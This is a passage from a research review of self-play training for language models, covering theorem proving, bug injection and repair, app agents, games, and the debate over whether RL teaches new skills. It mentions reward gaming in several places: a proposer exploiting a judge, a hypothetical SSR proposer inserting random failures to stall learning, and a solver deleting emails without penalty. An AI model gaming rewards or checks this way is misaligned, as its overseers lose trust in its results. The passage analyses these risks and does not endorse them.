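The comparison doesn't show that the small model became the better prover. That would require giving both models the same number of attempts at theorems neither had practised on, and Bailey and colleagues report no such test. They call the larger model's score a yardstick, and it helps to show how hard the targets are. Performance on a particular list of theorems is also what matters to someone who only wants those theorems proved. But the result is weak evidence of how the trained solver would do on new mathematics.

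The comparison with STP is more informative because both systems trained on the same 3,323 targets. SGS moved ahead after about one million generations, so a shorter experiment would have favoured STP.

### A reward that depends on a judge

Lean still checks every proof in SGS, so the Guide's mistakes can't train the solver to write invalid proofs. But the proposer's reward now depends partly on scores from the Guide, which is a language model. Its score for the same theorem might vary, and a proposer that trains for long enough might find theorems that the Guide scores too highly.

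The Guide also depended on another model and on the researchers' own judgement. The base model produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time, so the researchers trained it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, which raised the figure to over 99%. They developed the scoring rules by reading theorems from a long trial run and changing the instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

The Guide's rules, which people wrote, explicitly give a low score to conclusions that join many claims with "or". The low share of such theorems in the full SGS run therefore shows that the Guide enforced this rule, but not that a language model can recognise useful theorems in general, which is the paper's main hypothesis. A short program could count the "or" symbols and measure the length of the conclusion, and it would always give the same theorem the same score. Bailey and colleagues didn't compare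 the Guide with a fixed penalty of this kind.

The scoring formula also gives 3 of the 8 available points to a theorem with no relevance to the target, if the theorem is simple and has no unnecessary assumptions. A simple target with its variables renamed gets the same score. But copying would rarely be rewarded in SGS, unlike in *CompassPlay*, because the solver usually can't prove the target and R_solve would then be 0.

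The Guide's weights stay fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues expect harder targets to need a Guide that learns which theorems lead to a proof, for example from records of which theorems came just before the solver proved a target.

### New wording for the same problem

Repetition can also be hard to see. One question might describe ten rabbits and chickens with 28 legs between them, and another might describe ten cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels. The questions share few words, but both require solving x + y = 10 and 4x + 2y = 28.

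R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so it would treat these two questions as different. It also doesn't compare new questions with those from earlier rounds. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's penalty fell during training, as if the questions were becoming more varied, even though they increasingly repeated earlier ones. The share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

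R-Diverse translates each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. A second model turns each program into a list of numbers, and the system compares these lists by cosine similarity. The questions about rabbits and cars should give almost the same program. The program only has to capture the method, so it can be useful even if it contains a bug.

R-Diverse stores the results from every round and penalises a new question according to its highest similarity to any stored question and its average similarity to all of them:

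P = ½ · max(0, highest − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average − 0.25)

If the closest earlier question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.35, the penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, half the largest reward a question can receive for its difficulty. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it retains earlier skills.

The table shows average scores on seven maths tests.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
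|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

By round 5, R-Zero's smaller model had lost nearly all its gains, while R-Diverse was still improving. Removing R-Diverse's memory of past questions and its replay of old ones lowered the smaller model's final score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1 points.

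Neither R-Zero nor R-Diverse has a sound verifier, since both use the solver's majority answer as the label. Repetition and wrong labels could both contribute to R-Zero's decline. But R-Diverse also uses majority votes and kept improving for two more rounds, so repetition was probably a large part of R-Zero's problem. Five rounds is still a short run, with only 75 solver updates.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), nearly all the loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. Blocking a changing selection of words while the proposer wrote forced it out of its habitual phrasing and added about 15 to the effective number of question types. If most of the loss happens this early, a penalty that starts only once scores have levelled off may come too late.

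### Is there anything left to learn?

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi et al., 2026) argues more generally that self-play keeps working only if each round's problems contain more structure that the current model can learn, and that neither difficulty nor reward measures this.

They use a quantity called epiplexity. Imagine compressing a set of problems by first describing a model P that predicts them, and then recording whatever P gets wrong. Among the models that fit a given limit on size and computing, take the one that minimises the total length:

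|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the second term is the average length of the data X when encoded with the model's help. The epiplexity is |P| for the best model. A page that repeats the number 13 has low epiplexity because a tiny model can predict it. A page of random digits also has low epiplexity, because no model does better than guessing. Epiplexity is high when the data has complicated patterns that the model can find within its limits.

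Liu and colleagues estimate it by training a model on the problems and adding up how much better the model predicts each piece of text after training than on first sight. If the model's loss on a piece is 5 bits at first and 2 bits afterwards, that piece adds 3 bits to the total.

They then ran AZR's method on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for nine rounds. These are some of the results for abduction, where the solver has to find an input that gives a stated output:

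| Round | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Epiplexity, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 49 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 49 |
| 4 | 0.78 | −0.32 | 163 |
| 5 | 0.85 | −0.36 | 50 |
| 8 | 0.91 | −0.46 | 183 |
| 9 | 0.94 | −0.46 | 49 |

The solver's reward rose steadily while epiplexity fluctuated, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that rising rewards can hide a lack of progress. But the rewards in this table do show a problem. The solver's reward was close to its maximum of 1 and the proposer's fell each time, so the problems were becoming too easy.

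The jumps may come from how the estimate is made. All nine abduction values are either about 49 or between 163 and 183. Induction values are likewise about 76 or 460, and deduction values about 45 or 150. The estimate comes from whichever pass through the data gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the problems could select a different pass and change the estimate severalfold. Liu and colleagues also describe a decline in the solver's ability, but they report no test scores, only its rewards on self-written problems, which rose.

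Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. They argue that a model can learn something new from its own output, despite the common objection that everything in that output came from its weights, because some information is present but hard to extract. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore create a problem with little computation that takes the solver much more to solve. If the gap is too large, though, the answer looks random to the solver and it learns nothing.

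They propose three remedies:

- Pass the solver's improvements back to the proposer and the verifier, so that they keep up.
- Let the model grow, or give it more computing for each answer, as the problems get richer.
- Have the proposer look for outside material that suits the solver's current weaknesses.

They haven't tested whether these prevent a plateau. They acknowledge that epiplexity is a recent measure without wide validation, and that learnable structure isn't always useful. In SGS without its Guide, for example, a model could learn a lot about the style of those long "or" statements without getting better at the targets. The same cautions apply to the roughly 35% increase in epiplexity that the *Vocabulary Dropout* paper reports with its remedy.

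### Mixing in some human questions

R-Few, which Yu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero's method. It uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The proposer's prompt includes zero to five of these questions as examples. The solver practises on medium-difficulty questions, both human and self-written.

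Yu and colleagues also found that the variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only because the questions were getting much longer, and longer text contains more distinct pairs. The questions also became harder for a fixed model to answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. R-Few's questions got harder too, while their length and variety stayed stable.

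| Training | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

These are averages over nine tests in maths and general reasoning. R-Few's 3.0-point lead over R-Zero on the 8B model is the average lead across all nine, although the abstract describes it as a maths result. On the five maths tests alone, the lead is 3.4 points.

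With the larger model, R-Few slightly beat General-Reasoner, which trained on the whole collection, but with the smaller model it was 3.6 points behind. The comparison doesn't include a run trained only on the 11,600 human questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from keeping the proposer from drifting and how much from practising on good questions with reliable answers. The solver also trained for only 100 steps, so R-Few may delay a plateau without preventing it.

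### Do these explanations agree?

All four groups found that the usual training signals can look good even when the problems have stopped being useful. But they measured different things, and only two used a program to check the answers.

| Work | What checks answers | What the researchers measured | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | Lean | Targets proved, form of the proposed theorems, solver entropy | Unsolved targets and a quality judge |
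| Li and colleagues | Majority vote | Repetition across rounds, test scores | A memory of past questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Python | Rewards and epiplexity | Growth and outside information |
| Yu and colleagues | Majority vote | Length, variety and difficulty of questions, test scores | 1–5% human data |

A remedy for one of these problems might not fix another. Theorems made of random claims joined by "or" could be very different from one another, so a memory of past questions might not filter them out. The Guide scores each theorem only against its target, so its scores wouldn't drop if the proposer wrote much the same theorem for a hundred similar targets.

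No experiment has compared all these remedies on the same problems. *CompassPlay* comes closest for theorem proving, since it uses SGS's targets and base model and includes the SGS reward as a baseline. But its proposer starts from proved theorems, so it lacks the link to unsolved targets, which produced most of SGS's gain. The difficulty reward and CompassPlay's own reward each led to just over 2,000 proved targets in 150 rounds. That is hardly more than the 1,977 that the best reinforcement learning run in the SGS experiments proved without a proposer in about as many rounds.

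## Does it work outside short code and maths problems?

Self-play has improved models at repairing software, operating apps, playing simple games and answering questions about documents and satellite images. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model completed 60% of the test tasks after self-play, close to the 63% it completed after training on human-written tasks. But most of these systems check success less strictly than Python or Lean do, and some have no verifier.

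### What can go wrong with a longer task

An AZR problem needs only a program and an input, because running the program in Python gives the answer. A task with many steps needs a starting state, a goal and a test of success. For example, if a model is learning to handle customer service for an online shop, the proposer might write "cancel the customer's cheapest order". The starting state is a database with the customer's orders, the goal is the instruction, and the test is code that inspects the database afterwards.

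Any of these can be faulty. If the customer has no open orders, the task is impossible. "Cheapest" could mean before or after a discount, so a reasonable solution might fail. And if the test checks only that one order has disappeared, cancelling the wrong order will pass.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, deal with this by making the proposer use the shop's tools before it writes a task. The proposer must then supply an instruction, a test in code, an example solution and three examples of failure. The task is used for training only if the example solution passes the test and all three examples of failure fail it.

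This filter removes many broken tasks, but the same model writes every part of a task. If it wrongly treats the first order in the list as the cheapest, its example solution will cancel that order and its test will check for that result. The faulty task passes the filter because its parts are consistent.

Training on 800 self-written tasks raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average success rate across four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. Web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, accounts for over 60% of that gain. In airline booking, success rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. The proposer's weights stayed fixed, and the solver trained only on its successful attempts.

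### Breaking and repairing real software

Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), which researchers at Meta and two universities released in December 2025, starts from real software projects. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes how one model inserts bugs into these projects and then repairs them. The model receives each project's source code and everything needed to run it, but no instructions for running its tests.

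Suppose a shop's software gives free delivery on orders over $50. The proposer deletes that rule, so a test that checks it fails. The proposer then deletes the test too, to imitate real bugs, which often survive because no test catches them. The solver receives the broken software and the deleted test, which shows what the code should do, but no description of the bug in English.

The proposer submits five files, and a program checks each of them:

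| File | Purpose | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests | Enough tests pass on the original code |
| Test parser | Turns the output into a list of passes and failures | It reads the output reliably |
| List of test files | Identifies the tests to restore before marking | The files exist and include every test file the proposer changed |
| Bug patch | Breaks the code | Enough tests that used to pass now fail |
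| Test-weakening patch | Hides the bug | Some of the failing tests no longer fail |

A further check restores each changed code file on its own. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the bug, because that file seems unrelated to it. This also excludes bugs where two files need repair before any test can pass.

After the solver finishes, the system restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. Before the solver starts, the system also removes the project's version history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. If a repair fails, the resulting code can become a new problem, which adds the kind of mistakes programmers make by accident.

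These checks are strong by the standards of longer tasks, because the original code proves that a solution exists and the tests usually come from the project's own developers. But passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a repair is correct. If the only delivery test uses a $60 order, a repair that wrongly makes delivery free from $55 will pass.

#### Against training on human-written issues

Self-play raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. Both benchmarks describe the problem in English, so the skill carried over to a format the model had not seen in self-play.

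The researchers also trained the same model on the same projects using human-written or human-curated issues and their tests. SSR scored higher throughout training on both benchmarks. This comparison is stronger than AZR's because the starting model, projects and training settings were all the same. But the tasks also differed in form, since the self-play solver saw a test that specified exactly what the code had to do, while the other solver worked from an issue in English. So we can't attribute the whole lead to who wrote the tasks. The researchers put the evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified at about two points.

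The instructions to the proposer made a clear difference. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with bugs made by undoing past changes worked best. Training the solver on a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play runs gave worse results than training it on newly written ones.

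In SSR, basing the proposer's reward on the solve rate made almost no difference compared with rewarding validity alone, which fits the small effect of the proposer's reward in AZR. The full scheme gives the proposer −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs, and 1 − 1.8s for any other solve rate s. A bug that the solver repairs in one of eight attempts earns 0.775. The researchers think that a single number from eight attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard.

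#### How a clever proposer could stop the learning

In one of the SSR researchers' examples, the proposer inserts code that fails at random 80% of the time, then scrambles the whole project so that the solver can't find that code. Running the tests twice might expose the randomness, but the proposer could prevent this by making the result depend on the exact text of the solver's repair. Each repair would then get the same result every time, but whether it passed would still be a matter of luck.

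A simpler strategy would also work for the proposer in AZR. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves. The problems stay at the right difficulty but cover only one skill.

These strategies are theoretical, and SSR's proposer might never discover them. But the researchers conclude that this kind of self-play, unlike self-play in chess, should stop before both sides reach their best strategies. They recommend starting from varied real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

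### Tasks that the proposer has already done

In SSR, the original code shows that a bug can be repaired, but a task in an app comes with no such solution. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the proposer carry out each task itself.

The proposer first explores the apps and states what it intends to do. It then carries out the task and writes an instruction that describes the result. The system saves the final state of the apps as the reference. The proposer has already reached that state, so it must be reachable, as with the tasks that Alice set for Bob. The proposer can also mark subtasks, and the system saves the state at each one.

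For example, the proposer might find a restaurant bill in a note, enter it in an expense-sharing app, request a payment from a friend and tick off an item on a to-do list. The solver starts from the same state and sees only the instruction. A program compares the solver's changes with the proposer's saved changes. The solver's reward is 1 if the final states match, and otherwise it is the share of subtasks the solver completed.

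Partial rewards help when every attempt fails. Here are four failed attempts at a task with four subtasks:

| Subtasks completed | Reward for the final state only | Advantage | Reward with subtasks | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | +1.34 |

This group would not change any weights without subtasks, which teach the solver to repeat the attempts that got furthest. In AppWorld, 22% of attempts earned no reward late in training, compared with 39% in a run without subtasks.

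The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, with a bonus for each subtask and each type of action. Liu and colleagues checked whether the bonus produced pointless subtasks and found that a larger share of the proposer's steps contributed to the final task when it marked subtasks.

The saved state is a reliable check only if the instruction describes it accurately. If the proposer requests $20 from Anna and writes "ask Anna for her share", a solver that correctly works out a share of $18 will fail. The filter checks that the apps and objects in the instruction appear in the proposer's run, but not that the instruction matches what the proposer did.

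In AppWorld, the comparison also covers only apps that the proposer changed and that the instruction mentions, so a solver could delete some emails while splitting the bill and still get full marks. The researchers acknowledge that these checks measure whether a task was completed, not whether it is safe or appropriate.

#### How close does it get to human tasks?

The final tests use each benchmark's own criteria. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, and ScienceWorld does the same for science experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

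| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero's method | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging Agents | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero beat both other self-play methods in every test. On AppWorld, it scored three points lower than training on human tasks, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated tests of the same model. On the two text worlds, training on human tasks was clearly better, by 7 to 11 points.

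Self-play could save a lot of human work on AppWorld, whose creators reported spending five months on its data. But the models trained on both self-play and human tasks did best. Part of their advantage may be due to longer training, because they had 200 steps of self-play before their 150 steps on human tasks.

Exploring first made a large difference. When the proposer wrote AppWorld tasks without trying them, and the system used the solver's most common final state as the reference, the score was only 29.5. Exploration raised it to 45.8, and subtasks raised it to 59.7. R-Zero's method, as adapted here, also relies on the most common final state but scored 47.3, so details other than the type of check must matter a lot.

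### Games where the rules decide

Other games need no proposer, for the same reason chess doesn't. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, with the same rewards as AlphaZero.

The two sides don't have equal chances. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for instance, so a win by the second player is stronger evidence that it played well. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline for each side of each game, much as AZR does for each role and task. With a single update rule and no such baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its answers shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

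With the baselines, playing games improved average scores on eight maths and science tests:

| Model | Before | After self-play | After imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

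The base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two models that had already had instruction or reasoning training gained 2 points or less. This suggests that much of the benefit came from learning to reason at length and give a readable answer. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the 4B model's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together, and such a small card game seems unlikely to teach much mathematics.

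Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach habits such as working through cases one by one. GPT-4.1 found this habit in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of maths solutions from late in training. But it found expected-value calculations in 78% of the game transcripts and only 28% of the maths solutions.

An opponent that improved with the model also helped. When the model trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains on other tests levelled off. Training against random moves made the model collapse. The researchers also cite self-play win rates of 50% to 52% as evidence of continued learning. This is less convincing, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against a recent copy of itself.

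### Questions about documents and images

In SPICE, the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer. The solver can't see the passage, so it has to answer from what it already knows or can work out.

In one example, the passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, for the same passage, it described an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses and asked how far away its star was, which the solver could work out from the other distances.

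The proposer's reward depends on v, the variance of the solver's marks:

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

A question that the solver answers correctly half the time gets a reward of 1. If the solver is right in only one of eight attempts, the question gets 0.37, while AZR would give it 0.875.

In SPICE, a program compares the solver's answer with the proposer's, but nothing checks that the proposer read the passage correctly. The document makes a sensible answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so SPICE has a weaker check than AZR, even though both compare answers by fixed rules.

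Liu and colleagues report that SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9, compared with 40.7 for AZR and 39.5 for R-Zero. In a separate comparison, training reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Scores also depended on the type of document. Maths documents alone gave averages of 53.4 in maths and 29.8 in general reasoning, while general documents gave 44.4 and 37.0.

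The size of SPICE's lead is uncertain because its main results, like the AZR reruns, contain suspicious matches between scores. On OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven scores exactly match the best score among the three comparison methods, including on MMLU-Pro, a test with thousands of questions.

#### Fixing the answer before writing the text

In *LONGZERO* (Wan and Chen, 2026), the model invents a few facts about a fictional world, together with a question and its answer, before it writes any documents. It then spreads the facts across eight long documents, along with similar facts meant to mislead. The answer can't contradict reality because the world is fictional, but the documents can still contradict one another.

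A program keeps a question only if its answer appears in the finished text. The model then tries each question several times, and the system discards those the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Wan and Chen found that the questions the model always got wrong were often faulty. Only 13% to 18% of the questions passed this last filter.

Average scores on five tests with long documents rose modestly, from 54.7 to 57.4 for a 4B model and from 44.6 to 45.7 for an 8B model. Both gains were slightly larger than those from training on questions built from existing documents.

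#### Programs that look at pictures

*GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies AZR's three tasks to satellite and aerial images. The proposer writes a program that, for example, counts the cargo ships in a harbour or compares the areas of two fields. In the deduction task, the solver must work out the program's output by looking at the image.

Python does the arithmetic, but a neural network has to find the ships first. If the picture shows seven ships and the network misses one, the stored answer is 6. A solver that correctly answers 7 then gets a reward of 0.83, while one that repeats the mistake gets 1. The program's answer is repeatable, but only the steps after the network finds the ships are reliable.

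After self-play, the average score across three benchmarks rose by 5.5 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 1.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. More than half of LLaVA's gain came from questions about area, where its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 40.3%. Some skills got worse, such as answering yes-or-no questions that require reasoning, where Qwen fell from 73.0% to 68.6%. Before self-play, Qwen already beat a specialist model trained on 11.1 million human-curated examples on two of the benchmarks, and it still did afterwards, a result that Ahn and colleagues stress.

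*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for existing images by having a model write code that draws them. Running the code shows whether it produces a picture, but the labels for the hard questions come from majority votes, as in R-Zero.

### When no program can check the answer

No fixed rule can determine which of two poems or pieces of advice is better. J-Zero and G-Zero extend self-play to such tasks by removing the verifier, so they are not examples of self-play with verifiable rewards.

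*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward model as a judge. The judge scores the solver's answers, and the solver gets more reward when the scores are high, while the proposer gets more when they are low. In each round, the judge also trains on pairs of answers that the researchers expect to differ in quality. It learns to prefer the solver's answer to the proposer's, and an answer assembled from smaller subtasks to one written in a single attempt.

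That expectation was often wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared the pairs, the answers assembled from subtasks won only 21% of the time in the first round and didn't win most comparisons until the fourth. The solver's answers beat the proposer's 88% of the time at the start and about two-thirds of the time later.

The results were still better than those of R-Zero and G-Zero. These are averages for Qwen3-4B-Base:

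| Training | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. But most of J-Zero's gain came from a fixed judge, an existing reward model built from preference data that people helped select. The term "zero data" therefore leaves out a large human contribution.

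Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use neither a judge nor a verifier. The proposer writes a question and a hint, and its reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's opinion of its own first answer. If that answer has T tokens, a₁ to a_T, the main part of the reward is:

δ = (1/T) · Σ [log π(aₜ | question, earlier tokens) − log π(aₜ | question, hint, earlier tokens)]

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The solver then learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint over the one it gives without it.

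A false hint can earn a high reward too. Suppose the question is which planet is hottest, and the solver correctly answers Venus. The false hint that the planet nearest the Sun is always the hottest would make "Venus" less probable, and the solver might then learn to prefer Mercury. The system discards the half of the pairs with the largest δ before training the solver, but it never checks whether a hint is true. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but the guarantee is only useful if the answers with hints are usually better.

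Progress on these tasks is also harder to measure, since tests of open-ended writing usually rely on models as judges. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these judges on 150 comparisons where length, formatting or tone could mislead them. On average, the judges chose the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time without written criteria, and 64% to 84% of the time with them. The comparisons were deliberately difficult, but a model that trains against a judge for long enough is likely to find similar cases.

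### Do released models train this way?

Meta does not appear to have trained its Code World Model on software-repair tasks that the model wrote itself. The model's reinforcement learning on software issues used human-written or human-curated descriptions and tests, and SSR started from a version saved before that stage. The other experiments in this section are research runs on open-weight models with at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the companies behind the leading models train them on self-written tasks.

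## Does it teach anything new, and how free is it of human data?

Self-play raised AZR's average score from 40.2 to 50.4, but that doesn't show whether the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. It might only have become more likely to give right answers that it already gave occasionally. It is also unclear how free AZR and similar systems are of human data.

### More right answers or more solvable problems?

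Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart with pass@k, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

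| Attempts, k | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. Training made the model produce one answer more reliably but lose the other. If training had taught it to solve problems that the base model never solves, the trained model would keep its lead even with a very large number of attempts.

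Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in many models trained with RLVR on human-collected problems. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and several others on maths, code and questions about images. The trained models led at small k, and the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Zhao, the lead author of the AZR paper, also worked on this study.

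Longer training widened the trade-off. In one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 kept falling. The base models could also solve almost all the AIME problems that their trained versions could solve. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, a model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at every k tested, so the test can detect when training extends a model's abilities.

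A high pass@k in maths can also come from luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning for the hardest problems it solved. On the school maths test GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, five of six did, but that sample is much smaller. Code is less vulnerable to lucky guesses because a program has to pass every test.

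### When random rewards raise the score

If RLVR mostly brings out what a model can already do, accurate rewards might not be necessary. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with increasingly useless rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| The model got a reward for | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
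| Its own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. But Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from the useless rewards, or got worse. The effect was also much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. On that test, rewards not based on the right answer changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

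Part of the gain may come from the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training raised the share with code to around 90% or more, even with random rewards. But this can't explain the whole gain. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

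Coin-toss rewards can favour a model's existing habits even though they carry no information about which answers are right. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to the clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction, a word at 10% can rise only to 12%, but the limit never stops a word at 90% from rising, because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Over many random updates, this difference can favour words the model was already likely to choose.

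Other researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had seen some of the test problems in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also suggests that random rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers.

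*Checking the Checkers*, however, describes work that found gains in other model families and calculated that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. The earliest barely improved even with correct rewards, while some from the middle stage reached high accuracy with random ones. So the effect seems to depend on what a model has already learned, and it isn't unique to Qwen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and found discrepancies. If the starting score is measured too low, any training will look more effective than it is.

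These experiments all used problems that people wrote, so they don't directly test self-play. But AZR's largest maths gains came from Qwen2.5 models on many of the same tests, and its one Llama run gained far less. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a version of AZR that gave the solver random marks, which would show how much of the maths gain depends on Python's marks being right.

### Learning to combine old skills

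The strongest replies to Yue and colleagues come from small experiments where the researchers control what the model knows at the start. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model first learned two functions, f and g, separately, without seeing them combined as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. So a model may have all the parts of a solution without ever having produced the whole solution.

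*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used pass@k to test this idea on questions that require combining information in the prompt with facts the model has memorised. When the model had first learned both component skills, it performed better after reinforcement learning than before, at up to 512 attempts per question. When it hadn't, that advantage disappeared at about 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the original model overtakes the trained one given enough attempts, but this may not be true of reinforcement learning in general.

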